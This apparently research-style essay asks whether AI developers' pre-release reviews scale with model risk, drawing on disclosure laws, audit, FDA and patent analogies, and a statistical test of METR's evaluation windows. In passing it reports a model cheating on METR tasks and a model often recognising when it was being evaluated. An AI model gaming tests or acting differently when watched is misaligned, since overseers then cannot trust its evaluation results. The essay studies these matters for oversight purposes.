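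The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company follows the Code. OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report and publishes details in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches. It publishes only a summary of the full safety framework it keeps for the Code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing how long each evaluation took, so outsiders may not learn whether the company met the Code's 20-day benchmark.

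OpenAI checks every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but a company that releases models often could use the exception repeatedly, and the older models may stay in use.

In August 2026, the US federal government set up its own tests, which President Trump had ordered in June in Executive Order 14409. Agencies had to design a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to trusted partners.

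An official said the White House had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking powers by the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House told only selected companies what the framework contains, and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It had also not confirmed which companies would take part, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*.

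The table shows what each set of rules lets the public see about the four indicators.

| Rules | Status, December 2026 | Review duration | External testing time | Sign-off | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Release date only | "Extent" of involvement | General process | Summaries for each model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Release date only | "Extent", which regulators might define | General process | Summaries for each model |
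| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Release date only | "Extent" of involvement | General process, redacted audits | Summaries for each model |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Nothing specific | A 20-day guideline | General process | Public summaries |
| US testing framework | Finished but unpublished, voluntary | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Because the US government's tests are secret, outsiders might not be able to tell when riskier models get more testing. If a dangerous model got 30 days of government testing and 5 days with METR, while a harmless one got only the 5 days with METR, the public would see 5 days for each. Outsiders also wouldn't know if a company declined to submit its most dangerous model, or submitted it for only a day. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so recording it as 30 days could overstate the testing.

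Outsiders also lose a useful measure of stakes: the government's decision that a model is "covered," which would let them sort releases by danger without relying on the developer's own rating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that there is no public definition of a covered model. It also points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes.

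The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. This would give the government more independent evaluators, but the public would learn no more unless the results, or at least the dates, were published.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions and the details of successful attacks secret, but they apply much less to a list of the models tested and the number of days each test took. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported.

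### When new paperwork looks like closer review

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 20-page document on risk that it presented as an explanation of how its existing practices meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anyone who measured review by counting documents would have recorded an increase, even though OpenAI had not claimed to be checking its models more closely.

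The same thing can happen with individual releases. Suppose a developer gives outside testers 10 days with every model. In one year it mentions this for 2 of its 10 releases. Then a law requires it to report external testing, and the next year it mentions the testing for all 10 releases. The number of releases with documented external testing has risen fivefold, though the testing hasn't changed. If the second year's models are also more dangerous, as newer AI models usually have been, the developer will seem to have increased its testing in response to the risk.

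Outsiders can reduce this problem by comparing releases published under the same rules. New York's law may not cause a large jump in January, because California already requires nearly the same report from the same companies. Rules that specified testing days would cause a much larger jump.

Reporting laws can also create a false pattern among releases from the same month. If a company reviews two models equally closely but only one of them took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, it has to publish a report only for that one. That model may well be more dangerous, so the company will seem to document its models in proportion to their risk, even though it is following a rule about computing power. The California Legislature noted that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

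Voluntary promises cause similar difficulties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight by 30 September. If later system cards start to mention board reviews, the boards may have begun to review releases, or the companies may have begun to disclose reviews that were already happening.

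A reporting duty can still lead to more scrutiny, because staff who have to publish a risk assessment must first carry one out. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the fine, so the embarrassment of being fined may matter more than the money. To distinguish more scrutiny from a fuller description of the old tests, an outsider can check whether the company added new kinds of tests or brought in new evaluators after the law took effect.

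### Redaction and danger

Developers have better reasons to withhold information about more dangerous models. A report on a model that can break into hardened systems might describe how it did so and which safeguards almost failed, while a report on a harmless chatbot contains little that could help a criminal. California, New York and Illinois all allow developers to redact information for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

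Redaction can hide a real increase in scrutiny. If a company publishes 80% of a 100-page report on a low-risk model and 40% of a 200-page report on a high-risk model, readers get 80 pages in both cases, even though the company wrote twice as much about the riskier model. A company could also use security as an excuse to hide a thin review, and readers would have trouble telling it from a thorough review that had been redacted for good reason.

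The California and New York laws require a company that redacts a report to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and to keep the full version for five years. Outsiders should record a redacted result as "withheld" instead of "not done", and note the reason given. Counting every redaction as a missing test would penalize developers most on their most dangerous models, and counting it as a completed test would reward them for hiding results.

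Most of the figures needed to test whether developers review riskier releases more closely would be safe to publish. An attacker would struggle to use the fact that METR had a model for 10 working days, that staff spent 900 hours on biological tests, or that a chief executive approved the release. A company that redacts the details of an attack for security reasons can still give the dates of the test that found it. If it also withholds the dates, outsiders should ask for a separate reason.

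### How developers could game the figures

Once people judge developers by a published figure, developers have a reason to improve it in whatever way is easiest. Suppose journalists start to rank companies by the length of their access windows. A developer that used to give an evaluator 8 days could offer 20 but cut the number of requests allowed per day to a quarter of what it was. The published window would be longer, but the evaluator could make only as many requests as in 5 days at the old rate.

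A developer could also start the window with an early checkpoint that differs greatly from the final model, or invite many evaluators and give each very little access. To make sign-off look stricter, it could add the signature of a director who never reads the report. Some of these changes, such as early access, would be hard to distinguish from good practice.

Developers could also game the definition of a new model. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides what counts as substantial. A developer could make a large improvement through several small updates without publishing a new report.

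Developers face some legal risk if they mislead the public about their reviews. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, so advertising a 20-day evaluation could be illegal if the evaluator had very little access to the model. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Many ways of gaming the comparison would probably be legal.

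Developers can game the comparison most easily when they publish only a single figure. If a developer also had to report how many requests the evaluator ran and how many days it spent on the final version, the slow 20-day window would look much worse than the fast 8-day one. The evaluator could confirm those numbers without revealing anything about the model, if its agreement with the developer allowed it.

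## How other fields have measured review effort against risk

Like AI developers, auditors, drug regulators and patent examiners have to decide how much checking a case needs before they approve it. Researchers have measured review effort in these fields much more precisely than anyone has measured it at AI developers, mostly by obtaining internal records.

### Audit hours and audit fees

An auditor who misses something serious in a company's accounts can be sued, so some clients are riskier to take on than others. Suppose an ordinary client pays $100,000 for 1,000 hours of work, and a riskier client of the same size pays $130,000. The fee alone doesn't show whether the riskier client's accounts got more scrutiny. The auditor may have spent 1,300 hours on them at the same hourly rate, or may have worked the same 1,000 hours and charged 30% more per hour to cover the risk of a lawsuit.

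Bell, Landsman and Shackelford (2001), in *Auditors' Perceived Business Risk and Audit Fees*, used confidential survey data from a large international accounting firm, covering 422 audits, to separate the hours auditors worked from the fee they charged per hour. They expected both to be higher for riskier clients. At this firm, high risk increased the hours but made no difference to the hourly fee.

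Audits can take longer for reasons other than risk. In *The Production of Audit Services*, O'Keefe, Simunic and Stein (1994) used one large firm's records on 249 clients from the late 1980s, which listed hours separately for partners, managers, senior staff and junior staff. According to *An Analysis Of Firm Level Auditor Tenure On Audit Hours*, which tested the results on 75 audits from four firms, the hours depended on the client's size and complexity as well as its risk. An AI model with more features also takes longer to test, even if it is no more dangerous, so an outsider who ignored complexity could mistake the extra testing for extra caution.

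O'Keefe and colleagues also tested whether auditors need less time as they get to know a client, and found no significant effect. That is a reason to ask for evidence when an AI developer justifies a short review by saying it reused tests, though automated tests are probably easier to reuse than an auditor's knowledge of a client.

*Audit labor usage and fees under business risk auditing* reports that, in 165 audits from 2002, staff at every rank spent more hours on riskier clients. Ojala and Collis compared Finnish audits from 1996 and 2010, before and after new standards on audit risk. By 2010 auditors were spending more hours on owner-managed companies and fewer on low-risk clients. A similar comparison could show whether an AI reporting law had made developers' reviews more sensitive to risk. Other changes could also affect the result, as they could have over the 14 years between the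 Finnish samples.

Auditors don't always respond to higher risk. At ten Chinese audit firms, they didn't change their procedures or use more skilled staff when risk was higher. The studies that did find a response share a weakness with the AI comparison, in that the auditors judged the risk themselves. A client may have come to seem riskier because its audit dragged on.

Hours alone also can't show whether the extra work caught more mistakes. *The Economics of Audit Production*, a study published by the US audit regulator, found that audits were more effective when experienced team members, such as managers, spent more time on them. The lead partner's time made no measurable difference. This mildly supports the view that specialists' work matters more than an extra signature on an AI release. But lead partners may spend longest on audits that are already going badly, which would hide any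 good they do. To find out what review time achieves, researchers need cases where it changed for some reason other than difficulty.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline might provide such a reason. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the FDA has promised to review nine out of ten new drugs on time. The limit is six months for "priority" drugs, which treat something existing drugs treat poorly or not at all. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997.

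A 2008 study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA objected at once. It had been unable to replicate the numbers and was sending the journal a detailed letter, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The researchers corrected their analysis and still found the link, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*.

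An FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. That leaves a small and probably unusual set of drugs to compare them with. If only 10 of 100 drugs were in that set, one more withdrawal among them would raise their withdrawal rate by ten percentage points.

Carpenter returned to the question with other colleagues and more data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) begins by showing that deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Under the six-month limit for priority drugs, a drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance of approval had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the FDA had deadlines.

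Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, were 3.27 times as high. Both figures allow for the disease, the year, whether the drug had priority, and the company's experience. They suspect that review suffers most in the final stage, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing a drug's risks.

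Although the deadline doesn't depend on the drug, the drugs still under review when it arrives may differ greatly from those approved earlier. If reviewers approve easy drugs early and spend months asking questions about difficult ones, more of the difficult ones will reach the deadline. Drugs that reach it might then have more safety problems however long the FDA took. Statistical controls can adjust only for differences that researchers can measure.

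FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli pressed this objection in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the earlier paper left out obvious confounding variables (other differences that could explain the result) and that its data contained clear errors. When they analyzed a corrected dataset, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which the three wrote with two colleagues, used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and again found no association between the timing of approval and later withdrawals or boxed warnings.

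That second result is weaker than it sounds, because only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn for safety. If half the drugs had a rushed review, and rushing doubled the chance of withdrawal, about two-thirds of the withdrawals should come from the rushed half. But a standard test would show a significant difference only if at least 10 of the 11 came from that half, which would happen about 8% of the time. The chance of detecting such an effect is higher with the 30 boxed warnings, but still below 50%. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Hass, Lutter and colleagues, 2006), which Nardinelli had helped write, warned against judging drug safety by withdrawals because they are rare and can depend on things other than safety.

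The FDA clearly hurries to meet its deadlines, but whether this makes drugs less safe is still in dispute. Better evidence may come from deadlines that aren't tied to any one drug's review, such as the end of the year. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied how approvals were spread over the calendar. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made 18.64% of their approvals in December, when an even pace would give about 8.5%. Approvals also bunched at the ends of months and before national holidays.

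The drugs approved in these rushes later had more adverse effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to "desk-clearing", in which officials review less strictly in order to finish by a familiar date. If officials had only been clearing their easiest files before the holidays, the December drugs should have been safer than average. But they may have been approving doubtful drugs that had been waiting for months, so comparing approvals by date doesn't fully separate the effect of less strict review from the difficulty of the files.

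### Patent examiners who lose time when promoted

The US Patent Office has unintentionally come closest to running the right experiment. It gives examiners a set number of hours for each application, based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and expects them to work faster after a promotion.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. The table gives the hours allowed in two fields. Its last column shows how much more often, across all fields, the same examiner granted a patent after reaching each grade.

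| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | Starting point |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 points |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 points |

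The direction makes sense because the law requires the office to grant a patent unless the examiner can explain why the invention doesn't qualify. An examiner who runs out of time therefore has to grant the patent. After promotions that cut their review time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier sources.

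In most fields it is hard to separate the effect of review time from the difficulty of the case. Suppose examiners give hard applications 30 hours and grant half of them, and give easy ones 10 hours and grant 80%. Longer reviews would go with fewer grants even if the extra 20 hours never changed a decision. At the Patent Office, a supervisor generally assigns applications at random among examiners in the same technical field, so a newly promoted examiner gets the same mix of cases as before, with less time for each. Comparing examiners with their own earlier records also ensures that a difference in grants can't be explained by lenient people being promoted more often.

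Other changes that come with promotion could also raise grant rates. Examiners gain experience, but Frakes and Wasserman found that the grant rate eventually fell with years in a grade, then jumped again at the next promotion. Examiners also get pay rises within a grade without losing review time, and grant rates did not climb steadily with those. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign decisions with less supervision, which might make them more lenient, but most of the rise had happened by then. Allowing separately for years of experience reduced the total rise from 18.6 points to 10.3, which is still large.

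Hurried examiners might grant more patents simply because they make fewer unfair rejections. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use much the same criteria and spend more on each application. Patents that US examiners granted after losing time were less likely to be granted by those offices, so at least some of the extra US grants were probably mistakes.

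The study is limited by its use of the hours the office allots, since examiners may work more or fewer. Its results for junior grades also rely mostly on the minority of examiners who stayed in those grades for more than a year. The Patent Office sets hours by the complexity of the technology and adds none for the damage a wrongly granted patent could do. Its allotted hours would therefore fail a test of proportionality to stakes, though its data are the best available on the effects of review time.

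### What carries over to AI

Staff hours are the easiest measure for AI developers to copy from other fields. A patent application can take several years from filing to decision, but an examiner spends an average of 19 hours on it. AI reviews have the same gap between duration and effort, so a developer could measure effort by recording staff hours for each model, broken down by seniority and type of test.

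Getting those records out of the company is harder. Frakes and Wasserman obtained examiners' grades through freedom of information requests, which don't apply to private AI developers. An AI company could give researchers confidential data, as the accounting firms did. But readers could easily guess the identity of a leading AI developer from the dates and number of its releases, while the accounting firm in Bell and colleagues' study could stay anonymous among its competitors.

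A bigger problem is finding a change in review time that is unrelated to the model. The Patent Office changes examiners' hours under a general rule, while an AI developer can set the time for each release after seeing some test results. If a manager shortens a review because early results look reassuring, the models with short reviews will cause fewer problems afterwards, and outsiders may conclude that long reviews are unnecessary.

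Outside events that affect how closely a model is reviewed can help a little. The White House request that probably led to the UK AI Security Institute losing its early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 had little to do with how closely Anthropic wanted to check that model. A rival's surprise launch or an approaching holiday might similarly shorten a review. Each kind of event would give researchers at most a handful of releases to study, and the models would all differ.

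The small number of releases is a bigger problem for detecting small differences in access windows than large ones. Suppose access windows for equally dangerous models typically differ from their average by about five days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-day difference between high-stakes and low-stakes releases, a researcher would need about 16 releases in each group. Detecting a two-day difference would take nearly 100 in each. Testing the proportionality claim requires only the smaller sample, which researchers could obtain if developers disclose enough.

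There are too few releases to check whether longer review prevents severe harm. If one release in 100 caused such a harm after a short review, and one in 200 after a long one, the same calculation shows that detecting the difference would take about 4,700 releases in each group. Both calculations treat releases as independent, which is optimistic because one company's models share training methods, tests and staff.

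Milder outcomes, such as boxed warnings for drugs, are more common. For AI, they could include jailbreaks that outsiders find after launch, safeguards that the developer has to repair, and incidents that it reports. But researchers would have to compare models of similar danger. Among the FDA's 219 drugs, those with priority review were 3.51 times as likely to get a later boxed warning, and the length of the review had no visible effect. More people will also try to break a dangerous AI model, so more of its faults will be found.

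A better way to check outcomes is to have someone else examine the same case, as the European and Japanese patent offices do. An independent tester could spend a fixed amount of effort on every model after release and count the serious problems the developer had missed. The tester wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe and would examine obscure models as closely as popular ones. Finding the worst problems would still require access to versions without safeguards, which the developer controls.

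An AI developer's reviewers also have different incentives from the reviewers in these studies. Patent examiners and FDA officials work for the government, although company fees covered about half of the FDA's spending on new drug reviews in 2008. Auditors depend on their clients for income, but they can bill for extra hours and can be sued if they miss something. When an AI developer's reviewers take another month, their own employer pays for it and launches later. The finding that auditors spent more hours on riskier clients is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer would do the same.

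The effect of less review time also depends on the default decision. A patent examiner who runs out of time has to approve the application, so less time means more approvals. The same is true of an AI company that releases a model whenever its tests find nothing alarming, but not of one that adds restrictions whenever it can't rule out a danger, as OpenAI did with Astra.

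## A test of the claim, tried on the public record

An outsider could test the proportionality claim by ranking one developer's releases by danger and checking whether the more dangerous ones had longer reviews, more outside testing, stricter sign-off and fuller documentation. To conclude from such a pattern that the developer examined its riskier models more closely, the outsider has to accept four premises:

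1. The stakes ratings don't depend on the reviews.
2. The indicators rise when scrutiny rises.
3. The releases with published figures resemble the ones without.
4. Nothing else about the riskier releases explains the pattern.

### Where the premises are weak

Even an independent rating of the stakes involves choices that can change the ranking. METR rates models by their "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these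 figures robust. Someone who already knew how long Sol's review had taken could choose the figure that gave the result they wanted, so the outsider should settle the ratings and the rules for producing them before looking at any review data.

The objection to the second premise is that an indicator can rise without any extra checking. METR describes its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as taking two weeks. According to its log, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and what turned out to be the final one on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. Most of the published results date from after the warning, so much of the two weeks contributed little to them.

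Documentation has a similar weakness, because a test adds to a card's length even if the card says little about it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card gave "barely any details" about one hallucination test, not even the number of questions. An outsider can reduce this problem by counting only work on the final version and checking whether several indicators rise together, since a developer is less likely to inflate all of them by accident.

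The third premise is doubtful because the companies under review influence what gets published. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's reports on Codex-Max and Sol. METR understood that the teams were checking for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions at their request. But it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information.

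The list of public evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also has gaps. It includes nine reports that cover OpenAI models, but none between November 2025 and June 2026, a period in which OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and none for Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical. An outsider should therefore start from a complete list of releases over a fixed period, mark the missing figures, and check whether filling them in with extreme values would reverse the result.

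The fourth premise is hard to test because newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides danger. Comparing one developer's releases, one evaluator at a time, removes differences in testing methods and in the house styles that Chae and colleagues found. The most informative comparison is between two models the same company released at about the same time, one much more dangerous than the other.

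### The test

Before collecting any review data, the outsider publishes the list of releases, their stakes ratings, the definition of each indicator and the reasons for which a release may be excluded. They then fit this equation separately for each indicator:

scrutiny = *a* + *b* × stakes + *c* × date + *e*

If the indicator is an access window, *b* is the number of extra days evaluators get for each step up the stakes scale, among releases from the same time. This slope of scrutiny on stakes should be positive if the proportionality claim is true. The date term, *c*, captures whether windows generally get longer or shorter over time, *a* is the starting level, and *e* is what the equation doesn't explain.

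Suppose a developer gives evaluators 5 days with every model in January and 11 days with every model in July. If its only January release was at level 1 and its only July release was at level 3, the windows would seem to grow by three days per level, even though the developer ignored the level when setting them. A second January release, at level 3 and also with 5 days, would show that *b* was zero.

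The outsider also has to decide in advance how large a slope would matter. For access windows, two working days per level might be a reasonable minimum. The result supports the claim if the whole plausible range for *b* is above two days, and counts against it if the whole range is below two days, even if *b* is slightly positive. If the range includes two days, the test can't settle the question. Without this rule, a developer could present any inconclusive result as consistent with its promises, and a critic could cite the same result as proof that the promises were empty.

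A developer that gives every model a generous 30 days would fail this test, even if it is more careful than one that passes.

The outsider should report the four indicators separately before combining them. An average could hide a conflict, such as evaluators getting more time with dangerous models while the company stops running expert biology tests on them. One possible rule is to call the result positive only if external testing time and documentation both support the claim and neither of the other two indicators counts against it. Sign-off should count for less, since a company's most senior people may already approve every release.

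Several other explanations could produce a positive slope or hide one:

| Explanation | Likely effect | How to separate it from stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar trend | Windows change for all models together | Compare releases from the same season |
| Size of the capability jump | The first model at a new level gets more time than equally dangerous successors | Compare a large jump and a small update at the same stakes level |
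| Evaluator capacity | Windows depend on the evaluator's staff and other work | Record staff hours and compare several evaluators |
| Competition | Windows shrink when a rival is about to launch | List rival launches before looking at the windows |
| Legal change | Windows shift when a rule takes effect | Compare releases under the same rules |

### Trying it on METR's windows

METR's work with OpenAI provides the longest published series of access windows from one evaluator and one developer. In release order, METR had 6 days with o1-preview, 7 with GPT-4.5, 15 with o3, 21 with GPT-5 and 14 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Newer models are usually more capable, so release order can serve as a crude stand-in for stakes, and using it requires no judgement about danger.

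Kendall's rank correlation, or tau (τ), measures how well two rankings agree. It compares every pair of releases. A pair is concordant if the later release had the longer window and discordant if it had the shorter one.

| Release | Window | Later releases with a longer window | Later releases with a shorter window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 6 days | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 days | 3 | 0 |
| o3 | 15 days | 1 | 1 |
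| GPT-5 | 21 days | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 14 days | – | – |
| Total | | 8 | 2 |

Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs:

τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

The result looks encouraging for the claim, as windows got longer in four out of five pairs. This coefficient shouldn't be interpreted like a Pearson correlation because, as Laurencelle explains, the two have different properties.

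Five windows could easily match the release order this closely by chance. They can come in 120 orders, all equally likely if windows are unrelated to release order. One of these has no discordant pairs, four have one, and nine have two, so 14 orders agree with the release order at least as well as the observed one does. Another 14 disagree with it at least as strongly. The exact two-sided p-value is the share of orders in either group, 28/120, or about 0.23. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

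The result also depends on the disputed length of the o3 evaluation. With METR's three weeks instead of OpenAI's 15 days, o3 and GPT-5 tie at 21 days, which leaves seven concordant pairs and two discordant ones. SPSS Tutorials' *Kendall’s Tau* gives a version of the formula, tau-b, that allows for ties:

τ_b = 2 × (7 − 2) / (√20 × √18) = 0.53

The exact p-value rises to 0.33. Using 10 days for Codex-Max, the time between METR's first access and its draft report, would not change the result, because that window would still rank third.

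The choice of releases makes a larger difference. OpenAI launched o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, and METR had it for 12 days, twice as long as it had o1-preview, the larger model. If o1-mini replaces o1-preview in the series, tau falls to 0.4 and the p-value rises to 0.48. An outsider who chose between them after seeing the windows could move the result in the direction they preferred.

### Ranking the same models by danger

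On the stakes scale used for the 2026 releases, o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3 all belong at level 1. METR found that o1-preview did not exceed the best public model METR had already tested, though it couldn't confidently set an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. OpenAI (2025) found no significant increase in safety risk from GPT-4.5, and it rated o3 below High in every category.

GPT-5 belongs at level 3, because it was public and OpenAI treated it as able to amplify known biological risks. Codex-Max should go there too, because METR found it a mild improvement on GPT-5 and OpenAI described it as "very capable in the cybersecurity domain".

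The three level 1 models had windows of 6, 7 and 15 days, and the two level 3 models had windows of 21 and 14 days. The riskier model had the longer window in five of the six possible pairs with one model from each level. Tau-b is 0.52, only slightly lower than before, but the p-value is 0.40, because four of the ten ways to choose which two models are riskier give a tau-b at least this far from zero. Even if both level 3 models had had longer windows than all the others, the p-value would have been 0.2. Changing the ranking therefore doesn't change the conclusion. The riskier models tended to have longer windows, which fits the proportionality claim, but the evidence is far too weak to support it.

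The two riskier models are also the two newest. On average, METR had them for 8.2 days longer than the others. Including release dates in the equation reduces this difference to 4.4 days, or about two days per level. But its 95% range runs from about 38 days less to 46 days more, which includes every plausible difference.

The result looks different when the models are ranked by METR's own scores. METR measured time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3, 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for Codex-Max. Among these three models, the most capable had the shortest window, and tau is −0.33. Three releases are too few for this to be statistically meaningful, and a time horizon does not measure danger. The scores may also depend partly on how long METR had each model.

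| Data used | τ or τ_b | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Release order, 15 days for o3 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Release order, three weeks for o3 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Release order, o1-mini instead of o1-preview | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Stakes scale, 15 days for o3 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Stakes scale, three weeks for o3 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| METR's time horizons, three models | −0.33 | 1.00 |

### Why Codex-Max had less time

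Both discordant pairs in the original series involve Codex-Max. If METR had had it for 22 days, the order would have been perfect and the p-value would have been 0.017. The interpretation of the result therefore depends heavily on why METR had less time with this one model.

The size of the capability jump is the most convincing explanation. GPT-5's time horizon was about 50% longer than o3's, while Codex-Max's was only about 18% longer than GPT-5's. METR had already concluded that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it studies, so it mainly had to check whether Codex-Max was such an improvement. METR also skipped most of its earlier work on whether the model might sabotage work inside an AI company, which it had examined for GPT-5. It is reasonable to spend less time on a narrower question, but the review window then depends on how much the model has changed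 rather than how dangerous it is.

The evaluator's capacity may also have mattered. METR takes no payment for this work and has to fit it around its other projects. By the time of Codex-Max, METR had a checklist of questions for OpenAI and a method it had already used on GPT-5, so it could probably do more in a day than before.

Competition is a possible explanation but harder to establish. Codex-Max came out five days before Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI shortened the evaluation to release first. Legal change explains the series of evaluation windows less well. The EU published its 20-day guideline in July 2025, the month METR received GPT-5, which might help explain why that window was the longest. But the guideline still applied in November, when the window shrank.

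### The UK institute and Apollo

The UK AI Security Institute's windows with Anthropic models suggest the opposite. It had about six working days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three with the newer Opus 4.6. Across two releases the windows can only rise or fall, so neither result could be statistically significant. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the institute had for at most five working days, gives a tau of −0.33.

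Including Mythos 5.1, with zero days, would lower tau to −0.67. But the institute probably lost its access because of the White House's request, so a sensible exclusion rule would leave that release out. An outsider who wrote the rule only after seeing the zero would struggle to persuade anyone that it was neutral.

Four releases would be too few to reach the 5% significance level in any case, even if testing time rose perfectly with the stakes. Four testing windows can come in 24 orders, and only the perfect order and its exact reverse would be that extreme, so the p-value would be 2/24, or 0.083.

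Apollo's work on Astra shows what a series with one evaluator can miss. OpenAI reported that Apollo tested Astra for three days and had fast access with visible reasoning for only two. Apollo found that Astra often recognised it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

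An outsider shouldn't add Apollo's three days to the end of METR's series, because Apollo and METR run different tests and may need different amounts of time. Doing so would lower tau from 0.6 to 0.07. But leaving those days out means the METR series doesn't cover Astra, the most dangerous model OpenAI has released. A separate series for Apollo would solve this, but OpenAI or Apollo would have to publish Apollo's windows for earlier models.

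### How many releases are enough

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real pattern. Suppose a developer tends to give riskier models longer windows, but not reliably, so that each additional discordant pair makes an ordering of the windows half as likely. Two models next to each other in the stakes ranking would then have their windows in the right order two-thirds of the time.

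With five releases, only a perfect order is significant at the 5% level, because a single discordant pair raises the p-value to 0.083. Under these assumptions, a perfect order would occur about 10% of the time, so the test would miss a real and fairly strong pattern about nine times out of ten. METR's inconclusive series is therefore hardly evidence that OpenAI ignored the stakes.

The test improves quickly with more releases. According to StatsDirect's *Kendall's Tau Distribution*, 84,592 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten items have a tau of at least 0.51, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.047. Ten releases could therefore have up to 11 discordant pairs out of 45 and still reach the 5% level. Under the same assumptions as before, they would reach it about 89% of the time. A tau of 0.6, the figure from METR's five windows, would be significant with ten releases.

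Ten releases is the minimum under favourable conditions, including a different stakes rating for every release. But a four-level scale produces many ties, and adjusting for the date uses up some of the information, especially if nearly all the dangerous models are recent. To detect a five-day difference between two groups of releases, an outsider would need about 16 in each, as calculated earlier.

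A developer that releases a model every month or two could reach ten releases in under two years. It would help if some were minor, because the test needs low-stakes models for comparison, but developers have the least reason to document these.

### What developers would need to report

Six fields for each release would be enough to make the test informative:

- **Dates:** when each evaluator first had access, when it stopped testing, when the company decided to release the model, and when it did so.
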